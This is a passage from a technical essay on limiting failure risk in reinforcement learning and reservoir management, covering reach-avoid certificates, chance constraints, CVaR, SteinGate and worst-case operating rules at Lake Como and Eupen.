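The linear program averages the reward and safety of two complete policies, which is correct if the vehicle picks one at random at the start of each run and keeps to it. But the published procedure picks again at every step. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, switching between them could steer the vehicle into the obstacle, even if each policy is safe on its own. The mixture therefore needs its own safety test.

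### Reach-avoid certificates

All of these methods estimate safety from runs. A certificate instead proves a bound on the probability of failure from a property that engineers can check one step at a time. In a *reach-avoid* task, the policy has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. The certificate is a function $V$ that assigns a number to every state. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 in unsafe states. In all other states outside the goal, it must fall on average by at least some fixed amount $\varepsilon>0$:

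$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t\big]\;\le\;V(s_t)-\varepsilon$$

If these conditions hold, the policy reaches the goal safely with probability at least $1-V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The steady fall means that the run eventually ends, either at the goal or in an unsafe state. The average of $V$ at the end is at most $V(s_0)$. Since $V$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ending in one is also at most $V(s_0)$.

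Suppose a robot in a narrow corridor starts three steps from a hole and seven from its goal. On each move, it steps towards the goal with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips back one step. If $x$ is the distance from the hole, $V(x)=0.4^x$ is a valid certificate because its average after one move is 92.5% of its current value. It bounds the failure probability by $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, while the true probability is 3.7%. This bound holds however long the robot takes, whereas an expected count has to cover every step of the run.

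A second neural network, trained alongside the policy, can represent $V$. The proof requires the condition to hold in every relevant state, including those no run has visited, so testing $V$ only on sampled states gives an estimate rather than a proof. Checking the condition in every relevant state requires a model of how the robot responds to its actions, and it takes a lot of computation when the state consists of many numbers.

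The certificate also depends on the accuracy of the model. If the floor is wetter than the engineers assumed and the robot moves forward with probability 0.6, the average of $V$ rises with each move instead of falling. The certificate is then invalid, and the true failure probability is 28%.

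## Limits on how severe failures may be

A chance constraint counts a 1% shortage in a city's water supply and a complete loss of water as one failure each. An alternative is to penalize each missing unit, so that larger shortages incur larger penalties. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared the two approaches and concluded that chance constraints are "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

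### Pricing the shortage

The approach they compared it with is *stochastic programming with recourse*. Recourse is whatever the planner can still do after the uncertain event, such as buying water from a neighbouring district. The planner looks for the decision with the lowest total of immediate cost and average cost of recourse. In a simple case, a reserve of $x$ units costs $c$ per unit, the need $D$ is uncertain, and each missing unit costs $q$:

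$$\min_x\; c\,x+\mathbb{E}\big[\,q\,\max(D-x,\,0)\,\big]$$

An extra unit of reserve costs $c$ and saves $q$ whenever the need exceeds the reserve. At the best reserve, the two balance:

$$\mathbb{P}(D>x)=\frac{c}{q}$$

If storing a unit costs 1 and being one unit short costs 10, the planner should accept a shortage 10% of the time. A chance constraint with 90% reliability leads to the same reserve. Wets (1996), in *Challenges in stochastic programming*, gives a more general version of this result but notes that it covers only a very restricted class of models.

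Hogan and colleagues build on Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence. In the reserve example, the recourse model and the chance constraint give the same answer at the original prices, but not when prices change. If storage becomes twice as expensive and a missing unit still costs 10, the planner should accept shortages 20% of the time. The chance constraint still allows them only 10% of the time, which now implies a price of 20 per missing unit. Hogan and colleagues argue that much of the practical usefulness is lost in going from recourse to chance constraints. They also examined published applications and found little evidence that modellers used chance constraints with the necessary care.

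Charnes and Cooper, who had proposed the method in 1959, replied to their critics in 1983 with *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*. They wrote that the critics had condemned the method in general on the basis of a very simple artificial example, and had analysed even that example incorrectly.

An error in the example weakens the case that chance constraints are deficient in general. It does not refute the charge that they are used carelessly, and they still ignore the size of a shortage. But the critics' verdict seems too sweeping. Wets gives two good reasons for using a chance constraint: a contract may fix the reliability, or the modeller may know how much unreliability the public will accept. His third reason, that it saves calculating the cost of recourse, is weaker. He adds that, whatever their reason for using the constraint, modellers should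 evaluate it by working out which costs would lead to the same decision.

A constant penalty per unit of shortage is also less sensitive to severity than it looks. In the reserve problem, suppose that every need above $x$ were ten times as large. The probability of a shortage would be the same, so the best reserve would be too. The planner would at least see the expected penalty rise, but the decision would change only if the penalty per unit increased with the size of the shortage.

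Prices work well when the remedy for a failure can be bought, as water can, but it is harder to put a price on deaths from floods. In *Reliability, Resiliency, and Vulnerability Criteria For Water Resource System Performance Evaluation*, Hashimoto, Stedinger and Loucks (1982) agreed with Datta and Houck that utility functions are very hard to construct, and added that such a function would probably not reflect the priorities of all the groups with influence on a public decision.

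Choosing an acceptable probability of failure still implies a price on life. Suppose that strengthening a dam costs $1 million a year and reduces the yearly probability of a flood that would kill 50 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. This saves 0.025 lives a year on average. If deaths are the only harm, the authority values a life at $40 million or more if it pays for the work, and at $40 million or less if it declines.

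### Reliability, resiliency and vulnerability

Hashimoto and colleagues suggest giving decision makers several measures of failure and letting them weigh these themselves. Let $X_t$ be the state of the system in period $t$, $S$ the set of satisfactory states and $F$ the set of failures. *Reliability* is the probability of a satisfactory state, $\mathbb{P}(X_t\in S)$. *Resiliency* is the probability of recovering in the next period:

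$$\gamma=\mathbb{P}(X_{t+1}\in S\mid X_t\in F)$$

Its reciprocal is the average length of a failure. *Vulnerability* describes how bad a failure gets. If $s_j$ is the severity of state $j$, and $e_j$ is the probability that $j$ is the worst state reached during a spell of failure, then

$$\nu=\sum_{j\in F}s_j\,e_j$$

For example, suppose a reservoir meets demand in 16 of 20 years. It falls short by 10, 30 and 20 units in three consecutive years and by 5 units in a later one. Its reliability is 80%. The two spells of shortage last two years on average, so its resiliency is 0.5. Their worst shortages are 30 and 5 units, so its vulnerability is the average, 17.5 units.

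Improving reliability can increase vulnerability. Hashimoto and colleagues mention levees, which hold back small floods and so encourage people to build behind them. A large flood then does more damage. They also describe the DC-10 airliner. When one lost a cargo door at high altitude, the sudden loss of pressure collapsed the cabin floor and cut the control cables. Airlines concentrated on keeping the door shut, but a door failed anyway and many people died. Some military aircraft had holes in the floor to let the pressure equalise, so they could survive the loss of a door.

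### Hedging

Reservoir operators can reduce vulnerability by *hedging*, which means delivering less than the full demand while they still have enough water to meet it, to avoid a larger shortage later. Under the standard operating policy, they always deliver as much of the demand as they can.

Suppose a reservoir holds 12 units and the demand is 10 in each of two seasons. Between the seasons, there is a 75% chance that 10 units flow in, and otherwise nothing does. In the first season, the standard policy delivers 10 units and keeps 2, while a hedging rule delivers 8 and keeps 4.

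| | Standard policy | Hedging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage in the first season | 0 | 2 |
| Shortage in the second season if no water flows in | 8 | 6 |
| Average share of seasons without a shortage | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Average total shortage | 2 | 3.5 |
| Average sum of squared shortages | 16 | 13 |

Hedging lowers reliability by 50 percentage points and increases the average shortage, but it reduces the worst shortage from 8 to 6. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly harm grows with the shortage. The standard policy is better if harm is proportional to the shortage, while hedging is better if harm grows with the square of the shortage.

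Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on a reservoir with a capacity of 40 million cubic metres that should supply 45 million for irrigation every summer. They defined the loss from a release $R$ below the target $T$ as

$$\ell_\beta(R)=\Big(\frac{T-R}{T}\Big)^{\beta}$$

and used stochastic dynamic programming to find the policy with the lowest average loss for each of several values of $\beta$. They then simulated each policy for 10,000 years. The last column of the table follows from the two before it. (The paper gives no unit for the average shortage, but a percentage of the target fits the other results.)

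| Exponent $\beta$ | Years with full supply | Average shortage, all years | Average shortage in a failure year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 6.6% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 3.2% | 29% |
| 1 | 87% | 2.5% | 19% |
| 2 | 62% | 3.5% | 9% |
| 3 | 41% | 5.3% | 9% |
| 5 | 19% | 9.1% | 11% |
| 7 | 15% | 12.4% | 15% |

With $\beta=0$, every shortage counts the same, whatever its size, so the program maximises reliability. When it cannot avoid a failure, it delivers as little water as possible and saves the rest for next year. The farmers get their full supply in 93% of years and almost nothing in the others. Setting $\beta=1$ lowers reliability by six percentage points and reduces the average shortage in a failure year from 94% to 19%.

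Vulnerability is lowest when the exponent $\beta$ is 2. It rises at higher exponents because those policies hold back so much water against a possible disaster that they often cause large shortages themselves. Hashimoto and colleagues consider exponents between 1 and 2 realistic. Operators often use simpler hedging rules. *Developing Seasonal and Long-term Reservoir System Operation Plans using HEC-PRM* (Lund, 1996), a guide for the US Army Corps of Engineers, includes versions based on a single trigger value and on storage zones.

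### A formula for the tail

The exponent influences severity only indirectly. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, limits it directly. Computing it seems to require finding the worst runs first, and these change whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids this:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_v\Big\{\,v+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-v,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

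This is the reserve problem again, with the threshold $v$ as the reserve. Each unit of $v$ adds 1 to the total, and each unit of a run's cost above $v$ is weighted by $1/\alpha$. The best threshold is therefore one that a fraction $\alpha$ of runs exceed. At that threshold, the second term is the average excess of those runs over $v$, and adding $v$ gives their average cost.

For example, suppose that seven of ten equally likely inflow scenarios cause no flood, and the other three cause floods of 10, 20 and 60 units. The worst 20% of scenarios (20 and 60 units) average 40. With $v=15$, the formula gives $15+5\times(5+45)/10=40$. With $v=0$ it gives 45, and with $v=60$ it gives 60.

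CVaR is easier to optimise than a probability because it responds to small improvements. If the operator reduces the largest flood from 60 to 50, CVaR falls from 40 to 35, but the probability of a flood is still 30%. The probability changes only when a flood disappears, so it cannot guide an algorithm that improves the releases in small steps. If each scenario's cost is a convex function of the releases, CVaR is convex too, and any local minimum is the best solution overall. When the costs and constraints are also linear, the problem is a linear program with one extra variable per scenario. Counting the floods would require a yes-or-no variable for each scenario, which would make the problem much harder to solve.

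A limit on CVaR also implies a chance constraint. If the average loss in the worst 5% of runs is at most 50, fewer than 5% of runs can have a loss above 50.

CVaR does not correct a badly chosen cost, though. In the hedging example, the total shortage in the dry case is 8 under both the standard policy and the hedging rule, so a CVaR limit on total shortage gives no reason to hedge. If the cost is instead the sum of squared shortages, the average cost in the worst quarter of runs is 64 under the standard policy and 40 under the hedging rule.

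### Flood risk on the Gatineau

Gauvin, Delage and Gendreau (2015), in *A robust optimization model for the risk averse reservoir management problem*, used CVaR to plan releases on the Gatineau river in western Québec. Hydro-Québec operates three power plants and five reservoirs there, but only the Baskatong and Cabonga reservoirs can store much water. The river passes the town of Maniwaki, which had major floods in 1929, 1936, 1947 and 1974. Some floods are unavoidable when snow melts in spring. If inflows stay two standard deviations above average for a month, Baskatong overflows even under a plan made with perfect foresight.

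The model covers 30 days. Its cost is the volume of water above the storage limits, added up over all days and reservoirs, with more weight on the critical ones. The release on each day is an *affine decision rule*, a fixed amount plus a response to the inflows so far:

$$R_t=a_t+\sum_{s<t}b_{t,s}\,\zeta_s$$

where $\zeta_s$ is the difference between the inflow on day $s$ and its average. The program chooses all the $a_t$ and $b_{t,s}$ in advance. Unlike the linear decision rule of 1969, it can decide how strongly to respond to each earlier inflow. Gauvin and colleagues also tried rules with several pieces, which can respond more strongly to a wet day than to a dry one.

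In the model, the rules must meet the operating limits for every inflow within three standard deviations of the average. The model gives upper bounds on the flood risk, shown here in millions of cubic metres.

| Decision rule | Mean | CVaR, worst half | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 2,780 | 5,570 | 9,770 |
| Two pieces | 1,110 | 2,230 | 9,770 |
| Three pieces | 326 | 652 | 9,770 |
| Two pieces, based on accumulated inflow | 1,090 | 2,180 | 3,740 |

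In every row, the bound for CVaR is twice the bound for the mean, apart from rounding. It could hardly be higher, because the worst half of the runs can account for at most the entire cost. Optimising CVaR at this level therefore gave no better bound than optimising the mean and doubling the result. A smaller tail, such as the worst 5%, would have been a more demanding test.

The more flexible rules had much better bounds than the affine rules but did not clearly outperform them in simulation. The simulated CVaR depended largely on fewer than four extreme scenarios, in which inflows fell outside the range the model covered and the flexible rules offered no extra protection. The flexible rules also took far longer to compute. For CVaR, the rule based on accumulated inflow took about 67 hours, compared with 69 seconds for the affine rule.

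Gauvin and colleagues then ran the policies on 12 historical years, six of which they had used to calibrate the model. The affine and more flexible rules broke limits only in the other six years, which were wetter. A competing method based on a branching tree of inflow scenarios caused no overflows at the reservoirs, but it far exceeded the flow limits at Maniwaki because it emptied Baskatong by sending water past the town.

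A better inflow forecast made a clearer difference. In *A stochastic program with time series and affine decision rules* (2016), the same researchers penalised the square of each flood volume, because larger floods do disproportionate harm, and updated the plan every day. The policy exceeded Baskatong's storage limits by a total of 1,514 million cubic metres over the 12 years when it used the historical average as the forecast, and by about 81 million when the forecast accounted for how long wet and dry spells last. But the excess flow at Maniwaki, added up over all days, rose from 28 to about 55 cubic metres per second. More elaborate forecasting models did badly because the melt of 2008 began with forecast errors more than ten times the standard deviation in the calibration years, and no choice of risk measure would have helped with such errors.

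### CVaR in reinforcement learning

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor published a way to optimise CVaR from sampled runs in 2015. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues used it as a constraint in work published in 2018. Their approach extends the state and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed threshold $v$, only the average of $\max(C-v,0)$ depends on the policy. With the accumulated cost $y_t$ in the state, as for a chance constraint, the program can charge this excess step by step:

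$$k_t=\max(y_t+c_t-v,\,0)-\max(y_t-v,\,0)$$

A run incurs no penalty until its total violation $C$ reaches $v$, and every violation after that is penalized in full. The penalties add up to $\max(C-v,0)$, so this is an ordinary problem with a limit on the average penalty, except that the program also has to learn $v$.

Tangri and Calliess point out that only runs in the tail contribute to the estimate. If the tail is the worst 5%, a batch of 100 runs provides five useful ones. That number stays the same as the policy improves, even though failures become rarer. But if 99% of all runs have zero cost, four of the five will typically have zero cost too, and the estimate will depend on whether the batch happens to contain a disaster.

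Yang and colleagues (2021) used more of the data in their worst-case soft actor-critic algorithm, which limits CVaR despite its name. Its neural network predicts the distribution of future costs for each state and action, so every step of every run helps train it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also limits CVaR. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* adds a second distance threshold, so that the robot incurs a cost before it hits anything.

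However, the tail seen from one state differs from the tail of the whole run. Suppose that 2% of a robot's runs lead to an icy slope, where it falls half the time, and each fall causes 100 units of damage. Falls then occur in 1% of all runs, so damage in the worst tenth of runs averages 10 units. For a robot already on the slope, the worst tenth averages 100. A limit of 25 on this average permits a policy that uses the slope when applied to whole runs, but forbids it when applied from the slope onward. A plan that is optimal at the start can therefore stop being optimal later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Gauvin and colleagues mention this problem, called *time inconsistency*, but do not solve it in their model.

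Engineers can extrapolate from observed events to estimate very rare ones. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) minimises CVaR with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record. Its peaks-over-threshold method fits a curve to the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold, then uses the curve to estimate the far tail. This helps only if the most extreme costs follow the same pattern as the moderately extreme ones. That assumption would fail for a robot that usually scrapes walls but falls down a staircase once in ten thousand runs.

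Tetteh and Fleming built an algorithm that predicts 16 quantiles of the future cost and penalises the average of the highest four. They tested it on two tasks in which a simulated robot has to run without going too fast, with a cost limit of 25. The average cost in the worst tenth of runs was 0 on one task and 1 on the other, compared with 597 and 97 for a standard Lagrangian algorithm. A version that penalised the average of all 16 quantiles, and so only the mean, also stayed within the limit on both tasks, and on one of them it earned more reward after the same amount of training. All versions used a penalty weight set by hand for each task, and this may have mattered more than penalising the tail.

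On four tasks with many hazards, no algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming compared brought the worst tenth of runs within the limit. They suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful. All runs of one running robot were safe and most earned a high reward, but only 7% of runs on a button-pressing task were both safe and high in reward. For the worst tenth to average a cost of at most 25, at least 90% of runs must have a cost of 25 or less.

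### SteinGate

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, avoid estimating the tail from a few runs. Their method compares the costs of recent runs with a reference distribution that engineers have declared acceptable. It first divides each cost by the limit and cuts the result off at 1:

$$\tilde C=\min(C/d,\;1)$$

The reference specifies the share of runs that should have no cost ($a_0^*$), the share that may reach the limit ($a_1^*$), and a smooth curve for the costs in between. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the shares among recent runs, and $w$ is the share in between, the discrepancy is

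$$D=\max(a_0^*-a_0,\,0)+\max(a_1-a_1^*,\,0)+w\,D_{\text{int}}$$

The last term measures how far the costs in between deviate from the curve. It relies on an identity that the statistician Charles Stein discovered. If costs follow a density $p$, then for every suitable function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f'(\tilde C)+f(\tilde C)\,(\log p)'(\tilde C)\big]=0$$

If the sampled costs follow a distribution other than $p$, the average is not zero for some $f$, and the largest average over a family of functions measures the mismatch. The program needs only the formula for $p$ and the sampled costs.

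The safety test adds $\lambda D$ to the risk of the reference distribution. If the total is within the permitted risk, the algorithm uses the next update to increase reward. Otherwise, it uses the update only to reduce cost. A Lagrangian algorithm instead combines both aims in every update, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ is large enough, the risk will, with high probability, stay within the permitted level after an update. The required value is proportional to the size of the policy change divided by a cautious estimate of $D$, so it grows without bound as the policy approaches the reference. The experiments used the same test settings for every task, so the theorem explains why the method might work but does not guarantee that the trained policies stay within the permitted risk.

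SteinGate was tested on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the share of runs within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average reward of those runs. Extreme value policy optimisation (Gao and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve to the far tail.

| Task | Constrained policy optimisation | Extreme value policy optimisation | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 25.8%, 19.2 | 98.8%, 3.7 | 98.7%, 9.8 |
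| Car, reach goals | 25.7%, 22.9 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
| Point robot, circle | 77.5%, 47.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 99.2%, 46.2 |
| Car, circle | 57.8%, 18.2 | 99.5%, 15.6 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

SteinGate was about as safe as the extreme value method and earned roughly three to four times as much reward on the goal tasks. On the first of these tasks, Tetteh and Fleming could not control the tail with any of four families of constraints. They trained for one million steps and Chemingui and colleagues for ten million, so longer training may partly explain the difference. Controlling the tail still sacrifices a lot of reward, since standard algorithms that ignore it earn about 25 on this task.

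The test treats costs of 26 and 2,600 identically, because both become 1 after the cut-off. The share of runs within the limit doesn't reflect the difference either. Chemingui and colleagues argue that once a run has exceeded the limit, the exact amount is secondary. That is reasonable for a battery that runs out or a motor that burns out at a certain temperature. For a flood, the amount matters, so SteinGate is open to the old objection that chance constraints limit the probability of a violation but not its size, although its designers call it tail-sensitive.

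### Averaging within the tail

A CVaR limit does distinguish a cost of 26 from one of 2,600, but it still limits an average, so mild runs in the tail can offset terrible ones. Suppose the average cost of the worst tenth of runs may be at most 25. A policy then complies even if one run in a thousand has a cost of 2,500, provided that the others have none. The same limit on the mean of all runs would allow that run a cost of 25,000, ten times as much.

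Engineers can add a second limit further into the tail, such as an average cost of 100 for the worst 1% of runs. A cost that occurs in one run in a thousand can then be at most 1,000. Limiting the average for the worst 0.1% would lower that maximum to whatever number they choose, but they would need 10,000 runs to have ten in the tail. Without further assumptions, they cannot establish the highest possible cost from any number of sampled runs.

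## Worst-case rules for reservoirs

Engineers can choose the bad cases themselves and require the dam to handle every one, instead of averaging over the worst runs. They did this long before anyone calculated the probability of a shortage. The main weakness of this approach has always been the choice of cases.

### The worst drought on record

In 1883 the engineer W. Rippl published a way to size a reservoir from a river's records, the *mass curve*. The engineer adds up the inflow since the start of the record, subtracts the demand over the same time, and looks for the largest drop in this running total. The reservoir has to hold that much water. With a demand of $D_i$ and an inflow of $Q_i$ in year $i$, the capacity is

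$$K=\max_{s\le t}\;\sum_{i=s}^{t}(D_i-Q_i)$$

Suppose a town needs 50 units a year and has eight years of records.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 70 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 25 | 65 | 80 |
| Inflow minus demand | +20 | +10 | −20 | −5 | +10 | −25 | +15 | +30 |
| Running total | 20 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 | −10 | 5 | 35 |
| Storage at year's end, capacity 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 15 | 40 |

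The running total falls from 30 after year 2 to −10 after year 6, so the town needs a reservoir with a capacity of 40. If it starts the drought full, it is exactly empty at the end of year 6. Planning for only the driest year would give a capacity of 25. The critical drought lasts four years and includes year 5, which is wetter than average but not wet enough to refill the reservoir. The drought's length makes the required capacity sensitive to demand. If the town needs 54 units a year instead of 50, the shortfall grows by 4 units in each of the four years, and the required capacity rises from 40 to 56.

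The calculation guarantees the supply if the river repeats its record, but does not give the probability that it will. If the climate stays the same, the next sixty years are as likely as the last sixty to contain the worst drought of the combined 120 years. A longer record can raise the calculated capacity but never lower it. Two towns that apply the same rule to similar rivers, one with 20 years of records and the other with 80, would therefore probably end up with different reliabilities that neither town chose.

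### Five bad years at Lake Como

The mass curve deals only with shortages. The manager of the Lake Como dam (in practice a committee) also has to protect the lake shore from flooding, and the lowest part of Como is the main square. In the early 1980s, researchers presented the manager with a detailed optimisation study that judged operating rules by average yearly water deficit, average flood days per year and average hydropower production.

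The manager was not satisfied with these objectives. Orlovsky, Rinaldi and Soncini-Sessa (1982) report in *A Min-Max Approach to Reservoir Management* that he was more interested in avoiding severe failures during extreme episodes like those he had experienced. Askew had already shown that a policy with the highest expected benefit can fail often. The manager's objection applies even to a policy that rarely fails, because the average number of flood days can be low even if the next big flood is as high as the last one.

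Orlovsky and colleagues therefore dropped probabilities and asked the manager which of the past 15 years had been the most critical. He named five. One was 1976, when a very dry summer led straight into severe floods in early autumn. The researchers then looked for rules that would do well in the worst of these years, using two measures:

$$\alpha=\min_t \frac{R_t}{D_t}, \qquad \beta=\max_t \frac{S_t}{S^*}$$

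Here $D_t$ is the water demand of downstream farms and power plants on day $t$, and $S^*$ is the storage at which the main square starts to flood. So $\alpha$ is the share of demand that users receive on the worst day of the year, and $\beta$ describes the highest flood.

For a chosen $\alpha$, a computer can find the smallest safe storage for each day, $S^{\min}_t$. It simulates the rest of the year under each of the five inflow records, releasing exactly $\alpha D_t$ every day, and raises the starting storage until the lake never runs short. This is essentially the mass curve calculation, repeated for every day of the year. The opposite simulation, with the gates fully open and a chosen $\beta$, gives the largest safe storage, $S^{\max}_t$. A condition on the final storage prevents the rule from doing well in one year by leaving the lake too empty or too full for the next.

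Any release is then acceptable if it meets the reduced demand and leaves tomorrow's storage between the two limits:

$$\max\big(\alpha D_t,\; S_t+Q_t-S^{\max}_{t+1}\big)\;\le\; R_t\;\le\; S_t+Q_t-S^{\min}_{t+1}$$

For example, suppose the lake holds 70 units, 30 will flow in today, the reduced demand is 5, and tomorrow's storage has to be between 40 and 90. The manager can release anything from 10 to 60 units, as far as the outlet allows. If the lake is so low that the upper limit on release falls below the reduced demand, the manager releases the reduced demand. If the lake is too high, the gates stay open. The limits for each day's storage are fixed in advance, so the manager only needs a forecast of today's inflow.

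In the five years, the manager's worst results were an $\alpha$ of 0.30, in July 1976, and a $\beta$ of 1.5, in October 1979, when the lake rose 1.36 metres above the main square. The calculation showed that a better rule could have lowered $\beta$ to 1.35 with the same $\alpha$, cutting the highest flood peak by about 30 centimetres without worsening the water shortage. Another rule would have kept the same flood peak and delivered substantially more water on the worst day. Orlovsky and colleagues recommended a compromise that improved both.

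Under the recommended rule, the range of permitted releases is wide in winter. In April and May the manager may release only the reduced demand until the lake is full enough, as he already did every year. The range narrows again in late August, when sudden heavy rain is common, and on 22 August the upper and lower limits on storage coincide.

The 30-centimetre figure needs some caution because the rule was tested on the same five years used to derive it. Its storage limits already took the October 1979 flood into account, while the manager at the time did not know the flood was coming. The comparison shows that operation could have been better in those years, but a fair estimate of the benefit in future floods would require years not used to derive the rule. The measure of shortage is also crude, because $\alpha$ is the same for a year whether users receive 30% of their demand on one day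 or all summer.

The range of releases is probably the method's best feature. A rule that prescribes a single number leaves no room for an unexpected request from a farmer or a power plant, and the researchers suspected that this was one reason why managers disliked such rules. They also point out that an operator could choose the release within the range that maximises average performance, so avoiding disaster in the five years would still take absolute priority. The researchers programmed the limits into a microcomputer, which the manager consulted every day. The published calculation leaves out the restrictions that the Ministry of Public Works had imposed on the real dam.

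### A year of record-dry months at Eupen

Engineers can also build a worst case by combining months from different years. The Vesdre dam near Eupen, in eastern Belgium, mainly supplies drinking water. Its operator follows a *rule curve*, which gives the lowest permitted water level for each time of the year. The curve is supposed to guarantee two years of drinking water from the start of any drought. *Comparison Between Robust and Stochastic Optimisation for Long-term Reservoir Management Under Uncertainty* (Cuvelier, Archambeau and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers derived it in the 1980s. They took the driest January on record, the driest February, and so on, and assumed that the river would deliver these twelve flows in sequence.

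The guarantee depends heavily on the assumed inflow. The reservoir has to provide 55,000 cubic metres of drinking water a day, plus 0.22 cubic metres per second for the river downstream. When full, it holds about 20 million cubic metres of usable water, which would meet both demands for about nine months without any inflow, and the river has to supply the rest.

A year made of record-dry months is much less likely than any one of them. Suppose a year had only two seasons, independent of each other, and there were twenty years of records. The chance that next year's wet season is as dry as the driest on record would be about one in twenty, and so would the chance for the dry season. The chance of both would be about one in 400, and the chance of both in two consecutive years about one in 160,000. Real dry months tend to occur together, which makes a record-dry year more likely than if they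 were independent, but having twelve months instead of two seasons makes it less likely.

Cuvelier and colleagues recalculated the curve in three ways. The first used every pair of consecutive years in the record as a possible drought, which keeps any tendency of dry years to follow each other. The second combined years in every possible order. For both, they calculated the storage that each scenario would require in each week and set the curve at each week's highest value. The third estimated a range of likely inflows for each time of year at a given confidence level, and assumed that the inflow would always be at the bottom of the range.

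With ranges at confidence levels from 95% to 98.5%, the last method gave workable curves. At 99% and above it gave none, because the assumed inflow was so low that even a full reservoir could not last two years. An apparently small change in the required confidence level can therefore make the difference between having to keep the reservoir slightly fuller and having no solution. A worst-case constraint gives the operator no rule to follow when there is no solution, whereas a method that minimises expected shortages would still produce one.

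The curve from the 1980s came closest to the 97.5% curve. The curve based on consecutive years corresponded to about 96.5%, and the one based on combinations of years to about 98%. The old curve is therefore a little too cautious by the first method and slightly unsafe by the second. At some times of the year, all the new curves allow a lower level than the old one, which would let the operator use more water for electricity. One of them requires a slightly higher level for about a third of the year.

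These percentages describe the inflow at one time of year, not the probability that the taps keep running. An inflow that stays at the bottom of its range for two years is much rarer than a single dry week, but a real week can be drier than the bottom of the range. Cuvelier and colleagues call their calculation of the ranges crude. The operator can use the comparison to see which curves are more cautious, but not how safe any of them is.

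Only nine of the 22 scenarios with consecutive years determined the curve, and removing the other 13 would have left it unchanged. Over the whole year, these nine had on average 14% more inflow than the others, because they included a few very wet years, but in their driest month they had 14% less. Inflow over the driest three months also separated the two groups fairly well, while inflow over the driest six months hardly did.

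A planner who had tested the reservoir only against the driest years would thus have missed some of the cases that matter. A manager who picks critical years from memory, as at Lake Como, could miss some too. Orlovsky and colleagues warn that the chosen years must contain extremes in every season when floods or droughts can occur.

### Worst cases of adjustable size

*Robust optimisation* gives the planner more control over how severe a worst case to plan for. The planner describes the uncertain inflows by a set with a size parameter $\theta$ and looks for the cheapest policy that works for every inflow in the set. At $\theta=0$ the set contains only the average inflow. As $\theta$ grows, the policy has to work for a wider range of inflows.

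The shape of the set matters as much as its size. The oldest version allows every inflow to take its lowest value at once, as in the Eupen calculation. *Optimal multiyear management of a water supply system under uncertainty* (Housh, Ostfeld and Shamir, 2011) instead uses an ellipsoid, a stretched ball around the average, which leaves out the corners where every inflow is at its worst at once. The paper tests this on an invented water system with a desalination plant and two aquifers (natural underground stores of water), whose water balance is calculated in the same way as a reservoir's.

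Suppose an aquifer starts with storage $S_0$, and its yearly recharge has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the years are independent, the total recharge over $t$ years has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t}\,\sigma$. With $P_i$ the amount pumped in year $i$, the robust version of the lower limit on storage is

$$S_0+t\mu-\theta\sqrt{t}\,\sigma-\sum_{i\le t}P_i\;\ge\;S_{\min}$$

If every year could be $\theta$ standard deviations below average, the safety margin would be $\theta t\sigma$ instead. Over ten years, that is more than three times as large.

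In the test, the smaller aquifer's annual recharge was 30, 40 or 50 million cubic metres, with equal probability. The average ten-year total is 400 million. At $\theta=3$, the plan has to work with as little as 323 million, while a fully conservative plan assumes the minimum of 300 million. The policies had to meet demand that grew 5% a year, and could replace pumped water with more expensive desalinated water. Housh and colleagues simulated each policy 1,000 times. A run counts as reliable if both aquifers stay within their limits in all ten years. Costs are in millions of dollars, and the last two columns include a penalty for any shortfall.

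| Policy | Mean cost | Reliable runs | Mean cost with penalties | Highest cost with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average recharge ($\theta=0$) | 985 | 48.6% | 1,075 | 1,778 |
| $\theta=1$ | 1,016 | 81.4% | 1,036 | 1,613 |
| $\theta=2$ | 1,051 | 97.7% | 1,054 | 1,451 |
| $\theta=3$ | 1,089 | 99.7% | 1,089 | 1,289 |
| Minimum recharge every year | 1,170 | 100% | 1,170 | 1,246 |

Increasing $\theta$ from 0 to 3 adds about 11% to the mean cost and raises the share of reliable runs from about half to nearly all. Making the remaining 0.3% of runs reliable costs another 80 million dollars. The extra spending protects against extremely dry decades, such as one with the lowest possible recharge in all ten years, which has a probability of one in 59,049. Housh and colleagues conclude that the policy with $\theta=3$ is clearly better than the fully conservative one.

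However, the mean cost including their penalties is lowest with a smaller set, at $\theta=1$, where almost a fifth of the runs fail. Someone who accepts the penalty as the true cost of a shortfall and cares only about the average should choose $\theta=1$. A planner who prefers $\theta=3$ either considers the penalty too low or wants to avoid the costliest runs. Choosing $\theta$ is therefore much like choosing a risk level and requires the same judgement about harm.

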